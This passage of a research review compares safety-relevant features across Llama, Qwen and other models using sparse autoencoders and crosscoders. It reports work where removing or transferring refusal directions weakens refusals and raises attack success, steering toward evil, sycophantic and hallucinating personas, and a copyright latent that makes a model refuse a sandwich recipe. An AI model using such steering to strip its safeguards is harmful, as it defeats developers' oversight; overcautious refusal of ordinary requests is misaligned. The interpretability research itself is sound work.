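The paper concludes that safety is concentrated in a few directions for text and spread over many more for pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. For pictures, removing five directions lowered refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 53. But a 5-point drop is too small to show that five directions contain most of the model's text safety. Removing 50 random directions also lowered refusals of pictures by 25 points, so almost half of the 53-point drop may be due to general disruption. The neuron results are stronger evidence of a difference between text and pictures.

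### What to expect from a text-derived safety feature

A safety feature found with text should work best when the harmful content is in the typed request. Five of the ten VLMs refused more than 90% of harmful typed requests, whatever picture came with them. Harmful text inside a picture should also activate the feature if the model can read it. When the question asked only for steps, the models refused 61% to 100% of requests with pictures of harmful text, but 10% to 93% of those with pictures of harmful scenes.

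The feature will probably respond more weakly to harmful scenes and need a separate threshold for them. A threshold chosen on text could flag every picture if images in general push the model towards refusal, as in Gemma 3. It could also miss harmful pictures if the image tokens don't resemble text, as in Llama with an ordinary projector. For each model, a developer could measure the feature on blank and ordinary pictures before setting the threshold.

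A persona feature may have one advantage over an object feature, because a monitor can read it on the words of the answer instead of on image tokens. A text SAE should represent those words better because they are ordinary text. But the image can still shift their activations. D'Incà and colleagues found the shift towards refusal at the last token before the answer, which is not an image token either.

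This shift could also make model families seem more alike than they are. If threatening pictures increase a caution feature in both Gemma and Qwen, ordinary pictures might increase it too. Yang and colleagues measured their safety latent on answers to harmful questions about pictures, so its activation could come from the question, the threat or the presence of any image. To separate these, a researcher could ask the same harmless question about a threatening picture, an ordinary picture and a written description of each. A feature that represents caution about the scene should rise for the threatening picture and its description, and stay low for the ordinary picture and its description.

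## Matching separately trained sparse autoencoders

To reuse a safety monitor in a second model family, a developer needs to know which of the second model's latents corresponds to the monitored one. The studies of Llama, Qwen and Gemma described so far compared latents mostly by reading their descriptions. A more systematic approach is to train an SAE on each model and pair the latents by calculation. (The alternative, one dictionary trained on several models at once, needs no pairing.)

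### Pairing latents by when they fire

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, expected SAEs from different models to learn somewhat different latents but arrange them similarly. To test this, they ran two models on the same text and recorded how strongly each latent fired on each token. They then paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most. For activations aₜ and bₜ on token t, with means ā and b̄, the correlation is

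r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Suppose the text is "Caution: wet floor", which both models split into four tokens. The table gives invented activations for one latent in model A and three candidates in model B.

| Latent | Caution | : | wet | floor | Correlation with A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| B1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.87 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |
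| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.47 |

A1 has a mean of 1 and B1 a mean of 2, so their deviations are (2, −1, 0, −1) and (2, −2, 0, 0). The products of these deviations add up to 6, which gives a correlation of 6/√(6 × 8), or about 0.87. The method therefore pairs A1 with B1. But A1 might respond to warnings and B1 to the first word of any sentence, and four tokens are too few to show the difference.

Lan and colleagues used far more text, between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens from web pages in the main comparisons. This is plenty for a latent that fires on months or countries, but a latent for refusing harmful requests might never fire on it. Its activations would then all be zero, and the correlation would be undefined. Adding conversations with harmful requests would help, but the text would also need harmless requests that the models refuse and harmful ones that they answer, to distinguish latents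 that detect harm from latents for refusal.

Lan and colleagues then removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained. The keyword rule could easily remove a persona latent, since persona latents in GPT-4o often activate most strongly on tokens with no obvious connection to their label.

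The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which usually means that they come from the same family. The main comparisons pair two sizes of Pythia (a series of small research models), Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. None compares models from different families. Lan and colleagues also tried pairing latents by meaning alone, which would remove this requirement, but the results were inconsistent.

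### Comparing the two sets of directions

Once the latents are paired, the next question is whether the two models arrange their decoder directions in the same way. Lan and colleagues used two measures that ignore rotation. The first, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every two latents within a model:

Dᵢⱼ = |dᵢ − dⱼ|

RSA measures the distances between pairs of features in one model and between their partners in the other, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. In the earlier example of two models that differ by a rotation, the caution and formality directions are √2 apart in both, so RSA would score the models as identical.

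The second measure is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It reduces each set of directions to its main axes of variation, giving matrices X and Y with one row per pair of latents. It then finds the weights u and v that maximize the correlation between Xu and Yv, repeats this for further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear map can turn one reduced set into the other. Because this map may stretch the space as well as rotate it, SVCCA is more lenient than RSA.

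Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Shuffling the pairs at random lowered the scores to 0.009 and 0.0004. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer never matched better than chance. At layer 25 of the two Llama models, SVCCA was only 0.3, even though the filters kept just 7% of the pairs.

Even Gemma 1 2B and its own chat version had an RSA score of only 0.25, with an SVCCA of 0.84, so the score of 0.195 may not be as low as it looks. The Gemma comparison used different SAEs, so it is only a rough guide to how high a score can go.

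Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that fire on related words, such as "rage" in the emotions group. The table gives SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Group | Pythia: latents | Matched | Shuffled | Gemma: latents | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
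| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). Each group also scored higher than random sets of latents of the same size. Small groups get higher scores by chance, so a study of perhaps 20 safety latents would need a shuffled baseline too. None of the six groups concerns caution or harm.

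The researchers also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, and found very little similarity. The scores therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned, not only on patterns in the text.

### What the score says about a single latent

A high score for a whole dictionary is weak evidence that any one pair of latents is matched correctly. If the filters keep 20% of the 16,384 latents in each Gemma dictionary, about 3,300 remain. RSA then compares about 5.4 million distances, and a single latent affects only 0.06% of them. Matching a caution latent in one model with a latent for French in the other would hardly change the score.

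Larger sets of latents can also be similar in one way but not the other. Lan and colleagues mention that latent pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. So latents that fire on the same tokens can have quite different geometric relations to one another in the two models.

A high score still suggests that a linear map between the models might work. To test representational agreement, a researcher could fit this map to all the pairs except those related to safety, then steer one model with the caution direction mapped from the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors might transfer between models in this way, but they did not test it.

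### Two SAEs on the same model

If a caution latent in Gemma has no partner in Llama, Llama may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it. Even SAEs trained on the same model often fail to match each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

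By this standard, two separately trained SAEs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large. Arditi and Chen's three-seed check used the same SAE throughout, so it didn't test whether separately trained SAEs learn the same latents.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and responded to single characters inside longer words. Retraining an SAE doesn't remove features from the underlying model, Llama 3 8B or Pythia, so the second SAE must have represented the same information differently or left it out.

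How much should a failed search change our minds? Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a second model has a certain caution feature. If it does, its SAE has a 30% chance of containing a matching latent, and if it doesn't, there is no match. After a failed search, the probability that the model has the feature is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

The failure therefore lowers our estimate only from 50% to 41%. If the chance of a match had been 75%, the failure would have lowered our estimate to 20%.

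In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They compared only decoder directions, requiring a cosine of 0.7, and their dictionary had 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose's for Pythia. Many latents reappear almost every time and some almost never, and the proportions of these two groups depend heavily on the type of SAE.

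| SAE type | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% of other runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |

These SAEs have roughly 60 active latents per token. The most stable type also reconstructs the activations least accurately. With TopK, more training reduced the share of latents that almost never reappear, but this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

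Gerasimov and colleagues found that these unstable latents mostly respond to surface features such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them barely harms the reconstruction or the model's predictions, so a caution latent that strongly affects behaviour is less likely to be unstable. However, unstable latents fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a refusal latent may also fire rarely in ordinary text.

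Unstable latents rarely match individually across runs, but together they span much the same part of the activation space. Suppose a model's caution occupies three dimensions, and one SAE has separate, orthogonal latents for warning, asking about intentions and declining. Another SAE might have a latent for an equal mixture of all three. Its cosine with each of the three would be 1/√3, or 0.58, so a cutoff of 0.7 would miss the match, although the mixture lies entirely within the space that the three latents span. Comparing groups of safety latents, as Lan and colleagues did with groups of latents for emotions and months, would be less vulnerable to this problem than looking for a single match for each latent.

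Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds. Two SAEs for Pythia-70m, trained on just 100 million tokens, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at the same layer. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the score was 0.94. A score of 0.3 between two different models could therefore mean either that the models differ or that the SAEs are unreliable. Training a second SAE on each model and comparing it with the first would provide a baseline.

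Shared seeds can cause the opposite error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Two of these SAEs with the same dimensions may therefore match better than independently trained ones would, for example in a comparison of Gemma 2 9B with its chat version.

A latent with a good description may not reappear in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable across seeds, but the latents' automatic descriptions could still score highly.

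### Why safety latents are easy to miss

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favors using them for whatever reduces the total error most. Harmful requests and refusals make up a small part of ordinary text, so an SAE may use few latents for them. It might merge several safety concepts into one latent or have no latent for a particular concept.

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng et al., 2025) measured how much the result depends on the SAE's settings. It trained SAEs with about 20,000 latents on layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and varied k, the number of active latents per token. It used paired texts with and without a given concept to find candidate latents, then counted those related to pornography, politics, violence or terror.

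| Activations used | k | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 505 |

Every row uses the same model, but the count ranges from 0 to 1,160. The SAE with k = 2,000 had the lowest reconstruction error, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful safety latents. Weng and colleagues explain that safety concepts occupy small regions of the activation space. As k grows, the latents spread out more evenly and fewer fall into these regions.

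Someone who analysed Qwen with k = 200 and Llama with k = 2,000 might conclude that only Qwen has safety features. Even two SAEs with the same k can differ, because the best k may not be the same for both models. These SAEs were trained on questions and answers about the four risky subjects, so a general-purpose SAE could well do worse, as Arditi and Chen found with one trained only on pretraining text.

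The counts also concern harmful subjects rather than a cautious character. A search for a safety persona would need paired texts that differ in how cautious the speaker is, such as a careful and a careless answer to the same question about ladders.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Some researchers would expect different models to have matching features even where SAEs fail to find them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and train on more data. The hypothesis also covers models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

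Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in an image model and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

s = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in model A. More capable language models shared more neighbours with image models.

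*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Many similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

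Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairing between pictures and captions many times and recomputing the best score each time. Centred kernel alignment, a measure that compares all the samples at once, correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The trend in SVCCA largely disappeared too, but the nearest-neighbour score still correlated at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

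Lan and colleagues rely on SVCCA, but they compared their scores with those of shuffled pairs, which accounts for the first problem. The gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is far too large to come from picking the best layers.

The strongest objection to the hypothesis is that the sample was small. A set of only 1,024 pictures may contain few vehicles, so two models can agree on the nearest neighbours of a car photo just because the set has no closer matches. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures. The agreement score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with 1 million or 15 million pictures.

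When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the sample, the agreement between image and language models stayed stable as the sample grew. These models seem to represent broad categories similarly but the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to a point.

The results are more encouraging for comparisons between language models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models the same captions and compared how they ordered items within a category. The orderings had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, even across families. Two families may well represent written descriptions of objects in nearly the same way, so failures to match their latents could often be due to the SAEs. But this comparison didn't test how models represent harmful requests or their own role as an assistant.

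*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. The paper points out that Gröger and colleagues compared neighbours at the local scale but numerical distances or similarities at the global scale. To separate the effect of scale from the type of comparison, it connects all the samples by the network of links with the smallest total length, then checks which links two models share. Models agreed on both these links and local neighbours, and agreement generally grew with model capacity. Agreement was much weaker at both scales when the lengths of the links also had to match.

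The same requests could be closest to a bomb recipe in two models but at different distances from it. A monitor that applied one model's threshold to the other would then flag too many or too few requests, even if the direction transferred correctly.

A safety feature also has to distinguish between similar requests, so agreement on broad categories isn't enough. A researcher could collect several thousand borderline questions about medicines, locks and chemicals, and compare their nearest neighbours in Llama and Qwen. If both models placed the same questions near clearly harmful ones, their representations of harm would probably be similar in some detail. The models might still not share a cautious persona, because a base model that has never learned to refuse could arrange the questions the same way.

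## One shared dictionary for Llama and Qwen

Training a single dictionary on two models at once can give every latent a direction in each model, so researchers don't have to pair latents afterwards. If latent 500 fires on safety warnings, its two decoder directions are presumed to be counterparts, and a researcher can steer each model with its own direction.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify photos. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of latents. At each training step, the method picks one model i at random, encodes its activations and reconstructs the activations of every model from the result:

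L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Encoderᵢ(Aᵢ)Dⱼ‖

Here Aⱼ holds model j's activations and Dⱼ is its decoder. A latent that is useful only for model i does nothing to reduce the other models' errors, so training favours concepts that all three have. The latents ranged from colours and curves to the faces of crowds, and the more widely shared concepts also tended to be more important. Some features were specific to DINOv2. None of these models generates text, so we can't tell from these results whether such a dictionary would capture a character.

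### How a crosscoder joins two language models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the idea to language models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made the last of these by training a Qwen3-8B model on the output of its larger R1 model. In earlier published work, researchers had used crosscoders only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

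Suppose models A and B read the same text and have residual-stream vectors x_A and x_B. Leaving out the offsets, a crosscoder computes

z = BatchTopK(½(E_A x_A + E_B x_B))

x̂_A = D_A z

x̂_B = D_B z

and training minimises the sum of the two squared reconstruction errors. The vectors x_A and x_B can have different lengths, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. An average of 200 latents stay active per token.

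How much a latent belongs to model A depends on the lengths of its two decoder directions. The relative decoder norm of latent i is

Rᵢ = |dᵢᴬ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

A latent with lengths 3 in A and 1 in B has a value of 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both reconstructions, and a value of 1 means it contributes only to A's.

The training loss favours latents with a relative norm near 0.5, which the two models share about equally. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more latent. A latent for medical vocabulary would reduce the error by 4 in each model, and one for a habit found only in Qwen would reduce Qwen's error by 6. Training would favour the medical latent because it reduces the total error by 8, even though the other latent would reduce Qwen's error more. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm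 of 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17, so almost all of them kept some connection to the other model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary before training begins. In the main Llama and Qwen comparison, 5% of the 131,072 latents can reconstruct only Llama's activations, another 5% can reconstruct only Qwen's, and the rest serve both. The medical latent can no longer displace the latent for Qwen's habit, because that slot can be used only to reconstruct Qwen's activations. Dividing the dictionary did not reduce overall quality, as both designs explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations.

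Training needs activations from both models for the same piece of text, but Llama and Qwen split text differently. If "1989" is one token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other, the method keeps adding tokens to the shorter side until the two strings match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each string. This matched 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts from start to finish, and most failures were chats with unusual characters. This step makes it possible to compare the two model families, whereas Lan and colleagues could compare only models that split text in the same way. The training set contained 100 million such pairs from the middle layers of the two models, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

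### A test with known answers

Nobody knows which features Llama and Qwen share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made 51 exclusive to each of two simulated models. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's copy of the shared concepts.

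The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because missing a dangerous feature is worse for an auditor than checking a harmless one. The consequences are different when the question is whether model families share a persona. A false positive is a shared feature that looks exclusive, so a DFC could make a caution feature common to both families look like two unrelated ones.

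The artificial data is also constructed so that the imaginary models' representations of every shared concept differ only by one linear transformation and a shift. A study of real models has to establish this, because Llama and Qwen might represent the same concept in ways that no such transformation connects.

### Three personas carried from Llama to Qwen

To check whether the dictionary aligns Llama with Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken used it to translate three persona vectors they had found without it. If Qwen behaves like Llama when steered with a translated vector, the result comes close to showing representational agreement as defined earlier, because they did not fit the dictionary to these personas.

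The vectors come from a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. A language model writes opposite system prompts for a trait, such as an instruction to flatter and an instruction not to, and questions that could bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the difference in the model's mean activations between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted vectors for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behaviour from Llama.

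To translate a vector v_A, they find the ten shared latents whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity with it. They then average the same latents' Qwen directions, using the cosines wᵢ as weights:

v_B = Σ wᵢdᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ

Finally, they rescale v_B to the length of v_A. For example, if there were only two latents, one for flattery with a cosine of 0.6 and one for marketing with a cosine of 0.2, v_B before rescaling would be three quarters of Qwen's flattery direction plus one quarter of its marketing direction.

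| Vector | Highest cosine | Some of the ten latents | Llama when steered | Qwen when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Sadistic violence, manipulation, jailbreak prompts | Dark and nihilistic | Manipulative and predatory |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Narcissistic first-person language, exaggerated sarcasm, offers of help | Excessive agreement and flattery | Excessive agreement and flattery |
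| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal writing, corporate language, numbered lists | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |

All three translations changed Qwen in the intended direction. But the paper gives only example answers and no success rates, so it isn't clear how often the steered Qwen flattered its users or made things up.

No single latent closely matches any of the three vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that a persona is a combination of several latents, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. If the ten directions were at right angles to one another, they would account for about 73% of the squared length of the evil vector, 62% of the sycophantic vector and 54% of the hallucinating vector. Several of them probably overlap, so the real shares are likely to be lower. A simple test of whether the ten latents are enough would be to steer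 Llama with the same weighted average built from its own directions. If Llama stopped flattering people, something essential would have been lost in reducing the vector to ten latents, before the translation.

The evil vector is the most convincing of the three. Its latents fit the label and resemble those for manipulation, fraud and jailbreaks that Arditi and Chen found in the same Llama model after harmful fine-tuning. It is also the only one that describes a whole character, since flattery and making things up are closer to single traits. But the two models differ most on this vector. Both became malicious, Llama as a nihilist and Qwen as a predator.

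The hallucinating vector is harder to interpret. Its closest latents concern formal style and the layout of lists, and one of them fires on colons and spaces. Steering a model towards official-sounding lists might be enough to make it fill in names it doesn't know. In that case, the experiment would have transferred a style of writing, and the made-up names would be a side effect. Steering Qwen with ten other shared latents about formatting would show whether they also make it invent prizewinners.

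A similar doubt applies to the other two vectors. A shared latent for sadistic violence means that both models have a direction that is active on such text. Adding Qwen's version, together with its directions for manipulation and fraud, might produce an evil character even if Qwen normally represents evil characters in some other way. A researcher could test this by extracting an evil vector from Qwen directly and measuring its cosine similarity with the translated one. A high value would suggest that the two models combine these directions in the same way.

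So the experiment gives real but limited evidence of representational agreement, for one pair of models, in one direction and at one layer. None of the three vectors tested represents caution or a safety-oriented persona. The same procedure could test such a persona by using opposite system prompts, one asking for a vigilant adviser and the other for a careless one, and then checking whether the translated vector makes Qwen point out risks that a user hasn't mentioned.

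### Carrying refusal across with a direct map

A researcher can also map one model's activations directly to another's, without a shared dictionary. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear map between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to transfer vectors for eleven concepts, including harmfulness and refusal. The table compares each model's own vector with one from the other family. The refusal score is GPT-4o mini's 0-to-10 rating of open-ended answers.

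| Model steered | Source of transferred vector | Harmful answers: unsteered / own vector / transferred | Refusal score: unsteered / own vector / transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B | 0% / 96% / 96% | 2.10 / 2.07 / 2.28 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0% / 88% / 90% | 2.84 / 2.22 / 2.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | 4% / 100% / 98% | 4.92 / 4.74 / 5.40 |

The harmfulness results look like almost perfect transfer. The refusal vector worked less well, but transfer doesn't seem to be the cause, because even a model's own vector slightly lowered its refusal score. The vectors had the intended effect when the models only had to choose between two given answers. Qwen's vector raised the probability of Llama 2's refusing option from 74.2% to 88.6%, and Llama 2's own vector raised it to 88.7%.

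These close matches say little about whether the models agree, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map to the texts that define the concept. Suppose each pair of texts gives activations h₁ and h₀, and the concept's vector is the average difference between them. If the map M fits these texts well, then

M·v_A = mean(M·h₁ᴬ − M·h₀ᴬ) ≈ mean(h₁ᴮ − h₀ᴮ) = v_B

The map therefore gives model B a vector very close to its own. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can usually fit the texts exactly, even if the two models have nothing in common. The same concern applies to the harmfulness vectors, although the argument holds only approximately for them because they are principal components instead of averages.

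Huang and colleagues also fitted maps to the texts for one concept and used them to transfer the vector for another. They report that this works too, which is much better evidence because the map was fitted without texts for the transferred concept. But part of the success may come from format. Seven of the eleven concepts use texts with the same two-choice layout, so a map fitted to one of them already captures how both models represent such questions.

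The best test so far for refusal comes from *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026). Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained their method, MATCHA, on a general set of 1,030 ordinary conversations. They fitted maps both ways between three Llama models, three Qwen models and Gemma 2 2B, all with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To weaken refusals in a Llama model, they mapped its activations into Qwen's space, applied Qwen's refusal direction there and mapped the resulting change back into Llama.

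This raised the attack success rate on three collections of harmful requests well above what other mapping methods achieved. Those methods disturb the model in much the same way, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the published averages cover all 42 ordered pairs of models, including 12 within the Llama or Qwen family, so the rate for transfer between families alone could be lower. MATCHA is also more flexible than a single matrix because it contains a small neural network and changes its layer weights with each input. Its success therefore doesn't show that Llama and Qwen differ only by a rotation.

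MATCHA's maps between models worked best when each layer of one model drew on several layers of the other, and clearly worse when it drew on only one. In the persona experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken used one middle layer per model, so they may have missed parts of a persona that Qwen represents in earlier or later layers. MATCHA's maps to and from Gemma were also consistently less accurate, so good transfer between Llama and Qwen may not extend to a third family.

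Sudakov and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect when one model would answer a trivia question wrongly. They then mapped another model's activations into the first model's activation space and applied the probe there. It performed only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 (chance is 0.5), depending on the models' relative sizes. A developer who transferred a caution monitor this way would need to retest it on the new model.

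Several other studies transfer steering vectors, but only within a family. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), a refusal vector transferred between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had the same effect as the receiving model's own, judging by averages over 15 answers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steers Llama 3 8B with vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, using a map fitted to the vectors the models use to score each possible next token. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) adds AI-persona vectors from Llama 2 to Vicuna without a map, and they still work because Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2. Models with a common origin or similar training data should be easier to align, so these results don't establish that vectors can be transferred from Llama to Qwen.

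### When a latent counts as exclusive

If Llama and Qwen represent caution differently, the difference might show up in the latents that a DFC assigns to only one of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken check such latents with an exclusivity score. They train a separate linear map between the two models, use it to translate the latent's direction from one model to the other, and steer both at eleven strengths on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 then rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 means that the two models changed in completely different ways.

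More of the DFC's exclusive latents received the top score of 5 than the ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided latents did. But a high score doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. A random sample of latents with a 5 includes Qwen latents for leap years and building materials, and Llama latents for winter weather and for hiking trails, which Qwen can presumably discuss too. In one printed example, a latent for floating islands made Llama describe an island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Qwen's collapsed answer shows that the map failed for this direction, but it is weak evidence that Qwen lacks the concept.

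Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar distinction. They claim only that an exclusive latent's direction has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, and leave open whether that model represents the concept.

Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's 6,553 exclusive latents and 351 of Llama's 6,553 as potentially important for safety or ideology. The table shows the largest groups with a specific subject, plus the manipulation group.

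| Subject | Exclusive to Qwen | Exclusive to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Cybersecurity and hacking | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | 22 |
| Psychological manipulation | 7 | 7 |

The two lists cover nearly the same subjects. Both models have an "exclusive" latent for jailbreak attempts, although they refuse similar requests. Some of the latents on these lists are probably false positives, because a DFC reserves 6,553 latents for each model however few real differences there are, and training uses them for whatever reduces that model's error.

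The duplication could also reflect a real difference between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the models produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms, with a single feature in one model corresponding to several in the other. Retraining the DFC with smaller exclusive sections would help distinguish the two explanations. If the jailbreak latents moved into the shared section and could steer both models from there, the duplication would have come from the DFC's design.

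The duplicates also complicate transferring a cautious persona. The translation method uses only shared latents, so it would leave out any part of Llama's caution that the DFC assigned to Llama alone. A transfer could then fail because of how the dictionary was divided rather than because the models differ.

### Refusals that belong to one developer

A few exclusive latents correspond to clear differences in behaviour. One latent exclusive to Qwen controls how closely the model's answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, the unsteered Qwen responds that it can't provide information on the topic. With the latent subtracted, it describes the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. With the latent added, it defends the government's actions as a way to maintain stability.

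The same feature had almost no effect in Llama across 30 questions about China. All five DFCs that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on this pair contained a version of it, including three that differed only in the random seed. Narrower latents, such as one for Hong Kong's political status, appeared in only some runs. The clearest latent exclusive to Llama, for claims of American superiority, appeared in four of the five DFCs.

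They also found a latent for Party-aligned answers in the DeepSeek model and present this as a replication. That model is built on Qwen3-8B, so it belongs to the Qwen family as defined here. The result shows that the feature survived DeepSeek's further training, but not that another Chinese developer's model acquired it independently.

In the comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting it makes the model attempt song lyrics or passages from novels it would otherwise refuse to write, although it mostly invents the text. Adding it makes the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, on the grounds that the recipe might be under copyright. The DeepSeek model does not refuse requests in this way, and the feature received the maximum exclusivity score.

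"Exclusive" here means only that GPT-OSS has the feature and the DeepSeek model doesn't. Other developers also train models not to reproduce copyrighted text, and a comparison with one of those models might put the copyright feature in the shared section. Still, the copyright and censorship features show that two models can differ both in what they refuse and in the internal directions behind those refusals.

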